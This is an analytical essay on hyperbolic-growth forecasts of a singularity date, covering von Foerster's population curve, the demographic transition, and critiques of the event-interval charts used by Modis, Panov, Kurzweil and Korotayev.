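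The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year between 1960 and 1974, faster than the 1.7 per cent on the original curve, but by only 1.7 per cent a year between 1974 and 1987, when the curve required 2.2. Because of its earlier lead, the population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s. Anyone who checked only the number of people would therefore have thought the forecast was doing well for about thirty years after growth had begun to slow.

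The two-point method shows the failure more clearly. The next table applies it to successive periods, using dates for each billion from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) and Yakovenko's figure for 2023.

| Period | Population at start and end, in billions | Singularity date from those two points |
|---|---|---:|
| 1930–1960 | 2 and 3 | 2020 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 and 4 | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 and 5 | 2039 |
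| 1987–2011 | 5 and 7 | 2071 |
| 2011–2023 | 7 and 8.06 | 2102 |

If population growth were hyperbolic with φ = 2, every row would give the same date, whereas exponential growth would move the date one year later each year. Since the 1970s the date has moved later faster than that, so population growth has been slower than exponential.

Demographers explain the slowdown by the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the earlier acceleration to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies, which kept more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to towns. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) also cites wider access to education as a reason for smaller families. The world's birth rate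 is now slightly under half what it was in 1960, about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for.

The demographic transition undermines the assumption behind the exponent. Von Foerster's group reasoned that a larger and better-organised population would live better, and that people who lived better would multiply faster. The first part held up fairly well, but the second failed because people chose to have smaller families as their lives became more secure.

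In *Footprints to singularity*, Bystroff instead attributes the slowdown to the planet's carrying capacity, the number of people it can support, and forecasts a population peak within ten years. But if shortages were the main cause, we would expect death rates to rise, or birth rates to fall first where food was scarcest. Life expectancy rose instead, and birth rates fell first in richer countries, a pattern that fits the demographic transition better.

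Alexander (2019), in *1960*, sees the slowdown as the end of a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The economist Michael Kremer had built a model on that loop. On Alexander's account, the falling birth rate "cancelled" the singularity by slowing the conversion of wealth into people who could do research. He suggests that AI could change this by converting money into researchers directly. Sandberg describes a related idea from Francis Heylighen, who thinks that as parents invest more in fewer children, progress may depend more on technology and less on population size. If Alexander or Heylighen is right, technology could still accelerate while population levels off, but the population record would no longer help to date the acceleration.

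Much of the commentary in 2026 was more favorable to the forecast than the demographers' had been. The historian Alan MacEachern, also in UA.News, said that von Foerster's calculations were for a time more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, and Canal 26 described the date as the limit of the model. Origo and UA.News were both wrong to call the predicted growth exponential, because exponential growth doesn't reach infinity on any date.

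### What an infinite value can mean

The simplest interpretation of an infinite value is that the model has stopped applying by that date. Bellina and his colleagues attribute the infinity to continuous equations, in which growth feeds back on itself at every instant. A population grows one person at a time, and a model that advances in separate steps never reaches infinity on a finite date.

If one of these curves grows in discrete steps, it never reaches infinity, but it still explodes a few steps after the continuous version would, unless something else stops it. Suppose X starts at 1 and gains a tenth of its square at each step. The continuous version becomes infinite at step 10, when the stepwise version has reached only about 6. The stepwise version then reaches 58 by step 13, about 16,000 by step 15 and more than 26 million by step 16.

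Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who later fitted their own date to population and economic data, interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change to come, comparable to a phase transition in physics. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they write that singularities don't occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

Rein Taagepera's model, also in Sandberg's survey, links population, technology and natural resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first, but several regimes could follow. If resources run out first, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes effective first, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth is faster than exponential but has no singularity date. Early data look much the same in all three cases.

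Population growth did change regime, but this only weakly supports Johansen and Sornette, because any hyperbolic trend must break before t* and almost any break could count as a change of regime. Their more informative claim is that the change will be fundamental and abrupt. The demographic transition was fundamental but hardly abrupt, since it began about sixty years before t* and spread across the world over several decades.

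Growth can also level off. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza altered the hyperbolic formula so that the yearly increase reaches a peak and the population then settles at a constant level. Yakovenko objects that the increase peaked around 2000, too early to match the singularity date of 2030 that the straight line gives. His own version replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. It fits the record from 1700 to 2023 well, but the fall, which would average about 75 million people a year, is not credible. About 60 million people die each year, so at current death rates the population could not shrink that fast even with no births. Origo cites the UN's projection, which starts from births and deaths instead of the shape of a curve and gives a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

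Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, argues that a curve that goes to infinity is a practical way to model AI, because people disagree about which level of machine intelligence would count as a singularity and the curve passes every level anyone could propose. In his illustration, AI improves exponentially while humans design it, then switches to φ = 2 when it becomes as capable as its designers and takes over the work. If AI's capability at first doubles every 18 months and humans start out a hundred times as capable, the switch comes after about ten years and the curve reaches infinity about two years later.

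Kendiukhov acknowledges that the exponent after the switch cannot be inferred from growth before it. The same exponential record is compatible with φ = 2, a higher or lower exponent, or no singularity. But he thinks signs of the new exponent may appear a little before the switch if AI is already contributing to its own design.

### Fitting hyperbolas to AI

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) applies the method to AI, half as a joke, and produces a countdown precise to the millisecond. It fits a hyperbola of the form k/(t* − t) + c to each of five measures: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the intervals between major releases; the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes; and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI.

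The single date that best fitted all five measures was always the latest date he allowed the computer to consider. This happened because a hyperbola with a very distant t* is almost a straight line, and a straight line fits noisy data quite well. He therefore counted a measure as hyperbolic only if the fit was best at some finite date and became worse on either side of it. Only the papers on emergence met this test, and their best fit was a Tuesday in 2034. When he left them out, the best date was again the latest one allowed.

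This test is sensible and worth applying to other singularity dates. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates, but his data don't support the claim about machines. Test scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could have gone to infinity however fast the machines improved. Copilot's share also had only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable constants fits perfectly for any t*. He took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

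The second half is better supported, though the number of papers on emergence also rises when researchers publish more about AI in general. Pedersen takes t*, the date in 2034 when the fitted curve reaches infinity, as the point by which the trend must either level off or give way to something new. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and ran the fit again. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because the test scores had no influence on it.

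## Charts of the intervals between major events

Forecasters have fitted hyperbolas to population counts, but no comparable count exists for history as a whole. Those who want to date a change in it have often used the timing of major events instead. If the intervals between events shrink by a regular rule, that rule may imply a date by which they shrink to zero.

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), which divided the past into phases of thought that he compared to ice, water and steam. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900 and thought it had ended at tremendous speed. He wrote that, by any measure of energy, society was a thousand times more powerful in 1900 than in 1800, which means ten doublings in a century. Under a "law of squares" that he borrowed from electricity, the average motion of each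 phase is the square of that in the phase before. He applied the same rule to durations, so each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one.

Adams squared the 300 years of the Mechanical Phase to give the preceding Religious Phase 90,000 years. For the Electric Phase that followed, he took the square root of 300, which he put at about 17.5, and so ended the phase in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about four, so an Ethereal Phase would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He also tried a Mechanical Phase of 400 years, which makes the next two phases last 20 years and about four and a half, and puts the end around 2025. Adams called the effect of the extra century negligible. It barely changes the length of the last phase, but it delays the end by more than a hundred years.

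He left open what would follow. Thought might become stationary for a very long time, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale, with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour.

The basic fault in Adams's rule is that the square root of a duration depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. Counted in months, the Ethereal Phase would have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Repeated square roots also approach one, so later phases would have levelled off at about a year each instead of shrinking towards zero, and he got a final date only by stopping the series. Dividing each gap by a constant to get the next avoids both problems, and most later writers have used some version of that rule.

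### From a list to a chart

For each milestone, an event-interval chart plots the time until the next one against how long ago the milestone happened. The list that forecasters have used most comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. The table shows six of the list's 27 milestones and the interval from each to the next milestone on the full list, with dates given in years before 2000.

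| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Next milestone | Years until it | Interval as a share of years before 2000 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4,000,000,000 | First cells with nuclei | 2,000,000,000 | 0.50 |
| First mammals | 210,000,000 | First flowering plants | 71,000,000 | 0.34 |
| First stone tools | 2,200,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 1,645,000 | 0.75 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | Techniques for starting fire | 16,600 | 0.46 |
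| The wheel and writing | 4,907 | Democracy and city states | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | Modern physics, radio, cars | 125 | 0.56 |

On an ordinary graph a metre wide, everything since the first stone tools would fit into the last half-millimetre. Chart makers therefore use a log-log plot, on which each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, the origin of life lies 9.6 steps along the horizontal axis and 9.3 steps up the vertical axis, because 4 billion is about 10 to the power 9.6 and 2 billion is about 10 to the power 9.3. The Industrial Revolution lies at 2.4 and 2.1, and the other four points fall close to the line between these two events.

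The slope of that line is almost exactly one. On a log-log plot, this means that the interval between one milestone and the next is a constant share of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. That share averages about a half in the last column. If it were always a half, each milestone would be half as far back as the one before it.

### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, printed four charts of this kind on pages 17 to 20. Each has the time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time to the next event on the vertical axis. The chart on page 17, "Countdown to Singularity", is a log-log plot of Kurzweil's own list of events. The chart on page 18 shows the same events on a linear horizontal axis, so the points seem to stay level for billions of years and then drop steeply at the right-hand edge. The chart on page 19 combines fifteen lists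 of key events, and the one on page 20 shows only Modis's milestones.

*Countdown to Singularity*, a note on Kurzweil's website, gives the sources for the dates on pages 17 and 18. It cites more than two dozen works, including papers on ancient microfossils and on the last common ancestor of the primates, a pictorial history of wheels, and the Computer History Museum's timeline.

Most of the fifteen lists on page 19 come from Modis's research. They include those by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and have between 12 and 47 events. Some cover the whole history of the universe, while the one by Johanson and Edgar covers only the human family tree over the last 4.4 million years.

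Individual lists accelerate much less smoothly than the combined chart. In Sagan's, the longest, nearly all of the acceleration happens between two long stretches that have hardly any. From 570 million to 41 million years ago, his events come 38 to 50 million years apart, largely because he went through the geological periods one by one. From 4,800 to 500 years ago, they come every 400 or 500 years.

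In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis looked for clusters of turning points across thirteen data sets to produce one set of milestones that represented them all. He averaged the dates in each cluster, which is why his final list puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, more than ten million years too late. Modis began with the big bang, but Kurzweil started the series at the Milky Way, which leaves 27 milestones ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

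Modis also used the intervals to estimate how much complexity each milestone added. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by an interval half as long must therefore have added twice as much complexity. Modis fitted a logistic curve to these increases and expected them to become smaller, whereas Kurzweil used the same dates as evidence of continuing acceleration.

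Kurzweil explains the charts by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg summarises it, each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage. Technology is one of those methods, so Kurzweil treats it as a continuation of biological evolution and plots both on one line. He concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for fundamental changes of method, grows exponentially, doubling every decade.

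### Why shrinking intervals reach a date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar chart in 2003. Kurzweil had plotted the time to the next event, but Panov plotted its inverse, the number of events per year. The 125 years after the Industrial Revolution become 0.008 events per year, and the 2 billion years after the origin of life become one event per 2 billion years. This rate is proportional to Modis's jump in complexity. Because shrinking intervals become growing rates, researchers can fit the rates with the growth curves they already use for population.

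Panov's own list has 20 entries, which he called phase transitions and numbered 0 to 19. It starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago, then the oxygen crisis 1.5 billion years ago, when oxygen from bacteria poisoned much of life. Later entries include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone implements, farming, the printing press, and steam power and the telegraph. The last two are the information revolution, which he dated to 1950, and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He found that the intervals shrink on average by a factor of about 2.67 from one transition to the next.

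To see why such a series reaches a date, call the first interval L and the shrinking factor q. The total length of all the intervals is

S = L + L/q + L/q² + L/q³ + …

Dividing every term by q gives the same series without its first term, so S − S/q = L, and therefore

S = Lq/(q − 1)

The intervals add up to a finite total for any q greater than 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. The interval between Panov's first two transitions is 2.5 billion years. With q = 2.67, the total is 2.5 × 2.67/1.67, or 4.0 billion years. The series began with life 4 billion years ago, so it should end about now.

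"About now" could mean any time within many millions of years, because the date of the first cells is that uncertain. Recent intervals give a more precise estimate. After any interval ends, the remaining intervals add up to its length divided by q − 1. Panov's last interval, from 1950 to 1991, lasted 41 years, and 41/1.67 is about 25, so the series would end around 2016. The interval before it, from about 1835 to 1950, gives 2019, and the one from about 1500 to 1835 gives 2036. The actual intervals don't follow the rule exactly, so the date depends on how a forecaster averages them.

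The factor q mainly reflects how finely the list maker divided history. If Panov had left out every other transition, the factor would have been about seven, but the series would still have ended at the same time. Modis's longer list has a factor of about 2.1.

### Korotayev's two curves

Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of history at HSE University in Moscow, applied Panov's change of variable to both lists. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he used Modis's milestones because Modis had published every date. He found Kurzweil's chart on page 17 more convincing but set it aside because he thought the source of its data was obscure.

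For each list, he used least squares to find the singularity date t* and the other constants that best fitted the rates. If y is the number of events per year and x is the number of years left before t*, the results are:

- For Modis's list, y = 2.054/x^1.003, with t* = 2029 and R² = 0.9989.
- For Panov's list, y = 1.886/x^1.01, with t* = 2027 and R² = 0.9991.

R² is the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped them and wrote the curves as 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.9/(2027 − t), where t is the year. These simplified curves have the same shape as the 1960 population formula. Both give roughly one milestone per century two hundred years before t*, one per millennium two thousand years before it, and one per billion years two billion years before it.

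Dropping the exponent from Panov's curve makes the rate at the origin of life about 25 per cent too high, because four billion raised to the power 0.01 is about 1.25. For Modis's list the error is at most about 7 per cent.

A curve can also have an R² of 0.999 and predict individual intervals poorly. The intervals on Modis's list range from 6 billion years to 45 years, so even large errors look small on a logarithmic scale. In the table of six milestones, the interval as a share of the elapsed time varies from 0.34 to 0.75, a factor of more than two, yet a line of slope one through the six points on a log-log plot has an R² of 0.998. The high R² is still good evidence that the rate is roughly proportional to 1/x over billions of years.

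The chart gives even less information about the date t*. If the date for Panov's list were 2004 instead of 2027, the time remaining would shrink by 0.2 per cent at the start of farming, 12 per cent in 1835 and 30 per cent in 1950. Nearly all the information about the date therefore comes from the last few entries, even though the chart covers billions of years.

### Hyperbolic or exponential

Korotayev disagrees with Kurzweil's mathematics mainly over the word "exponential". If the rate of milestones grew exponentially, it would always take the same time to double. In the table of six milestones, the rate rose 28-fold between the origin of life and the first mammals, doubling about every 790 million years. Between the invention of writing and the Industrial Revolution, it rose 20-fold, doubling about every 1,100 years.

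Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph where only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Modis's milestones bend sharply upwards on such a graph and form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, as a hyperbola does. When Korotayev fitted an exponential curve to the same rates, R² was 0.28, compared with 0.999 for a hyperbola.

On the hyperbola, the rate doubles each time half of the time remaining before t* passes. Kurzweil's figure of one doubling per decade therefore holds only about twenty years before t*. The curve for Modis's list had 129 years left in 1900, so a doubling would have taken about 65 years.

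Kurzweil's word "exponential" is correct if growth is measured per milestone. Each interval is shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones. Because the milestones come faster and faster, the rate grows hyperbolically with calendar time, and only this growth can be used to estimate a date.

Kurzweil's own equations don't produce a singularity at a finite date either. In Sandberg's account, the speed of technological growth is proportional to the world's knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. This gives ordinary exponential growth, the case φ = 1. Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, so knowledge grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Sandberg finds it unclear why those resources should not also depend on knowledge, since a richer and better-informed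 world could build more computers. With any such feedback, he says, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Korotayev tested only simple exponential growth, so his fits don't directly rule out Kurzweil's more complicated version.

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on the growth of computing power, not on these charts. Korotayev thinks Kurzweil never noticed that the curve on page 18 of his book is a rotated copy of the mathematical singularity he drew on page 23.

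The curve for Modis's list can also be extended past the last milestone, in 1995, by making each interval equal to the time remaining divided by 2.054. This puts the next milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the Industrial Revolution. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds AI as a milestone and rates it about as important as the internet. It counts fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire, one more than the older list, so AI seems to be the only addition. The curve predicted three by then. Modis expects change to slow down, and someone who expects acceleration might have found the other two.

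### Two lists without a common source

The best argument for taking the pattern seriously is that Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow found it separately. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, an updated version of his analysis, reports that neither knew the other was making a list of events. Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

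Korotayev compared Modis's and Panov's references and found no overlap. Modis had used only Western works in English. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Western works in Russian translation and three were in English. When Panov prepared an English version, he added a few articles from *Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Korotayev used the Russian list to keep these additions out of the comparison.

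Neither of them had fitted the curve that Korotayev used, so they could not have adjusted their dates to suit it. Korotayev was sceptical at first and had many complaints about how both men had chosen, described and dated their events. He changed his mind when their very different lists gave almost the same equation. He already knew of hyperbolic patterns in biological and social evolution from his earlier research, but he was surprised by how closely these curves fitted.

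He also describes the lists as only distantly related over much of their length, citing the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, for which Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven. But each of Panov's seven is fairly close to one of Modis's.

| Panov's transition | Years ago | Nearest of Modis's milestones | Years ago |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Rise of the reptiles | 235 million | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million |
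| Dinosaurs die out | 66 million | Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million |
| Many new kinds of ape | 22.5 million | First hominids | 28.5 million |
| Hominids separate from other apes | 4.4 million | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million |
| First stone implements | 1.8 million | First stone tools | 2.2 million |
| Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 |
| Standardised stone implements | 400,000 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 |

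No pair differs by more than about 27 per cent, which is a very small distance on a log-log plot. Scientists in Russia and the West study the same fossils and largely agree on the main episodes in the history of life, so lists drawn from separate sources can still contain much the same events. The lists share no references, which rules out copying, but that doesn't make them independent measurements, and their shared judgement about which events count as major is open to challenge.

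The lists agree on t* for a similar reason. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the next one comes 41 years later on Panov's list and 45 years later on Modis's. The intervals that cover the arrival of modern industry, which end in 1950 or 1900, last 115 and 125 years. Since recent entries determine the date, two lists with such similar endings would give similar dates even if all their entries before the Renaissance were different.

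Sandberg also describes a list by Robert Aunger, who used a stricter rule for choosing events and looked for new ways of controlling the flow of energy within systems. Aunger too found that the gaps between transitions shrink according to a power law. He expected the next transition to begin around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. However, he found that transitions had stopped getting shorter over the last century, and he thought this ruled out a technological singularity.

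Korotayev adds the population record as a third case, because von Foerster's curve has almost the same exponent and the same date, 2027. He warns that much of the agreement on the date is coincidence. Bellina and colleagues go further and say that treating the two patterns as one process is a mistake. The number of people is itself hyperbolic in the population formula, whereas only the rate of milestones is hyperbolic, and their number grows logarithmically as the time remaining shrinks. Modis's list gains about three milestones each time the time remaining falls to a tenth of what it was.

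They also offer a mechanism that would produce the milestone curve. If new things arise from combinations of existing things, and larger combinations are less likely to work, then each new element multiplies the number of workable combinations by a constant factor. The rate of new milestones rises by the same factor with every milestone, which gives a hyperbola in calendar time. The idea suits technology quite well, since inventors do combine earlier inventions, but it is less clear how it applies to milestones such as an asteroid collision. Bellina and his colleagues chose this form because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the transitions, so the good fit shows that recombination could explain the curve but gives little reason to think it does.

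### The dates

Other writers have used different events and different rules. In work published in 2001, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated a date of 1981 for the singularity and regarded the years since then as a period of slowing. According to Sandberg, Laurent Nottale and colleagues found that the main economic crises of Western civilisation come at shrinking intervals that converge on about 2080.

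Gerald Hawkins, an astronomer, dated what he called mindsteps, fundamental changes in how people think. His equation for the year of step n is

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + 1/4³ + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Each interval is a quarter as long as the one before. The sum in brackets approaches 1/3, and a third of 98,048 is about 32,682.7, so the steps converge on 32,682.7 − 30,629 = 2053.7, or late in 2053. The equation puts steps in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun, and in 1926 and 2021, with the next two in about 2045 and 2051. Sandberg points out that Hawkins had only five data points. His equation has three adjustable numbers (the starting year, the length of the first interval and the shrinking factor), so five points provide only a weak test of it.

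| Estimate by | Series of events | Date |
|---|---|---:|
| Adams | Phases of thought | 1921 or about 2025 |
| Grinchenko | Stages of evolution, including human society | 1981 |
| Panov | His 20 transitions | 2004 |
| Korotayev | Panov's transitions | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's 27 milestones | 2029 |
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps | 2053 |
| Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | about 2080 |

Some accounts overstate how closely these results agree. The historian Akop Nazaretyan wrote that several researchers had independently extended the curve and almost unanimously found that it becomes vertical around the mid-twenty-first century. Korotayev replied that Graeme Snooks, one of those researchers, had never calculated a singularity date, that Kurzweil had made no formal extrapolation of the curve, and that Panov's answer was 2004.

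The 23-year gap between Panov's date and Korotayev's is the most informative in the table, because the two men worked from nearly the same list. Panov fitted the whole series of transitions, including the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fitted the rates and used 1991 only to measure the interval that began in 1950. Korotayev doesn't describe either date as an error. The choice of method hardly affects the fit over four billion years, but it was enough to move the estimated date of the singularity by a generation. Panov's date had already passed when he published it in 2005, and he soon began to study the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

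## Whether the interval charts measure history or the choice of events

A list of milestones depends on its maker's choices as well as on the past, because nobody can include everything that happened in ten billion years. If list makers choose more events from times closer to their own, the intervals will shrink towards the present whether or not history has sped up.

### Evenly spaced events

Suppose a list maker has no theory of acceleration and only wants 27 events, the number on Modis's list, to look evenly spread from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago. She therefore spaces them equally on a logarithmic timeline.

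The list has 26 steps, and the oldest event is 2 billion times as old as the newest. If r is the factor for one step, then

r²⁶ = 10,000,000,000/5 = 2,000,000,000

which makes r about 2.28. Each event is therefore 0.44 times as old as the one before it, and the interval between them is the other 0.56 of the earlier event's age. If x is that age in years, the number of events per year is

1/(0.56x) ≈ 1.8/x

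Korotayev's formula for Modis's milestones is 2.054/x. The imaginary list gives the same kind of curve and nearly the same constant, although the calculation used only the oldest date, the newest date and the number of events from history. In Modis's actual list, the intervals average 0.54 of the time before 2000.

The two formulas measure x from different dates. Korotayev counts back from 2029, a date he got by fitting the curve, whereas the list maker counts back from the day she makes her list, so her intervals converge on that day. An evenly spaced list made in 1900 would have given a singularity date of 1900.

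A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), derived the same proportionality a few months after Kurzweil's book came out. It attributed the even spacing to list makers wanting to cover a very long period and to include recent events so that readers feel the timeline concerns them. A list maker today might reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but insist on radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the internet and the genome for the twentieth. Someone living in 1600 would have found just as many great events in the previous century.

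Modis's method also helped to space his milestones evenly. He sorted 302 dates from his sources into time buckets that grew logarithmically wider towards the past. He chose the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates, and he took one milestone from the peak of each cluster. He said this choice was not arbitrary, because the clusters were obvious when he plotted the dates on a series of ordinary graphs. That is a fair reason for using such buckets, but taking one milestone from each of a row of logarithmic buckets will always space the milestones roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

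History may still have accelerated. List makers may find a logarithmic timeline convenient because important changes do come faster now, and no choice of events could put cities or steam engines in the first two billion years of life. But an accelerating history and the usual way people choose events would produce almost the same chart.

### How memory treats the past

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own event list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* and then gave reasons to distrust it. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, with each entry half as far from 2040 as the one before. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, followed by the invention of the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The list continues to the post-war world at one lifetime and personal computers and the web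 at half a lifetime.

He allowed each date an error of roughly 10 per cent. At 512 lifetimes that is about 4,000 years, so he could easily find a suitable event. The next place on the list, 2020, a quarter of a lifetime before 2040, was still empty when he wrote. Someone completing the list now could fill it with the COVID-19 pandemic or with large language models.

Schmidhuber disclosed that he was born in 1963, was very interested in seeing the date of convergence, and perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040. This might lead him to notice patterns that suited him and ignore others. He thought Kurzweil's sources might have a similar bias, since all the historians were contemporary. A historian in 1525 could have noted that Western printing began around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the historian had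 kept halving the gaps, the series would have ended in 1540.

He suggested that people and societies might give equal memory to stretches of time that double in length going back into the past. A history book would then give as much space to the period from 320 to 640 years ago as to the period from 160 to 320 years ago. If each stretch supplied one milestone, the interval after each milestone would be half its age, and the rate would be 2/x. This is even closer to Korotayev's 2.054/x than the rate from the evenly spaced list of 27 events.

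Schmidhuber offered this as a question and did not test it on actual history books. He was still asking it when he updated the paper (Schmidhuber 2012). The rule is at least plausible, and the loss of records would strengthen its effect, since historians know far less about any one century of the Stone Age than about the nineteenth century.

### A correlation built into the axes

Each point on an event-interval chart plots the interval between two milestones against the time from the first milestone to the present. Because that time includes the interval, the two quantities are related regardless of the data. For example, the 125-year interval that begins with the Industrial Revolution is part of the 225 years from the Industrial Revolution to 2000.

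No interval can be longer than the time from its start to the present, so every point must fall below a certain line on the chart. The intervals also cannot all be very short relative to the time remaining if 26 of them have to reach from 10 billion years ago to almost the present. If each were a tenth of the time remaining, the 26th would still end about 650 million years ago. Most of the points for a list like Modis's must therefore lie in a fairly narrow diagonal band.

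Even random intervals would then give a high correlation. Suppose each interval were a random share of the time left before the present, with every share between a tenth and nine-tenths equally likely. Starting 10 billion years ago, 26 such intervals would, on average, reach to within a few years of the present. The shares would differ by a factor of up to nine, but R² on a log-log plot would still be about 0.99.

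Korotayev's R² of 0.999 is higher than that, so Modis's milestones are more regular than random draws. One likely reason is that Modis used logarithmic buckets. Plotting each interval as a share of the elapsed time would be more revealing because it removes most of the built-in correlation. On Modis's list, measured from 2000, these shares range from 0.34 to 0.90.

### The milestones that fix the date

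Because the last few milestones largely determine t*, it matters whether they agree. To check, one can take Korotayev's constant as given and ask what date a single interval implies. If a milestone happened in year t and the next came L years later, the formula 1/L = 2.054/(t* − t) gives

t* = t + 2.054L

The table applies this to six of Modis's milestones, using his dates and Korotayev's constant. The results are new calculations that neither man published.

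| Milestone | Year | Years until the next | Implied singularity date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Democracy and city states | 437 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| Invention of zero, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, scientific method | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

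The first two dates are 800 years apart. Earlier milestones give absurd results. The interval after the first mammals puts the singularity 64 million years ago, and the interval after the origin of life puts it 108 million years in the future. Only the last three milestones give dates close to one another, and those dates average 2026, near Korotayev's 2029.

The final interval, a gap of 45 years, matters most. It takes up 0.90 of the time remaining before 2000, whereas in an evenly spaced list it would take up about 0.56. Moving t* to 2029 lowers the fraction to 0.57, in line with the other intervals. Much of the difference between Korotayev's date and the date on which Modis's list ends therefore comes from this one gap.

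Both ends of that gap are uncertain. Modis's 1995 milestone combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. Tim Berners-Lee created the web in 1990, and the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. The interval after 1950 implies a singularity in 2032 if the last milestone is the web, and in 2059 if it is the completed genome. Fossils and documents can't settle which one a list maker should use.

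The recent milestones also have the weakest support in Modis's sources. Of his first twelve lists, he thought only Sagan's addressed the twentieth century, and he doubted its dates. He added a thirteenth list of his own, partly to fill this gap. The clusters for the last hundred years contain one entry each, so he could not estimate their errors from the spread of dates and gave them the average error of the other clusters. Pooling many sources reduces any one person's influence over most of the chart, but not over the recent milestones, which determine the date.

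Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists by a different method and got 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's milestones and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. They counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, so the 2058 date should be about 2038. Even after this correction, their two dates are 22 years apart, whereas Korotayev's dates for the same lists were only two years apart. They concluded that the estimate is ambiguous and depends strongly on where the data end.

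### Extending the line to the present

In September 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart on page 17 stopped about 30 years before the present. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Drum thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but he wrote that the singularity should then have been imminent, not 40 years away as Kurzweil predicted.

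In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's chart and argued that a log-log chart of this kind always points to "now". A chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800, and one drawn in 3006 would show a singularity then. Kelly also described graphs by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to become vertical at the right-hand edge. Extending the curve by ten years makes the steep part look almost flat, and a new steep part appears at the new edge.

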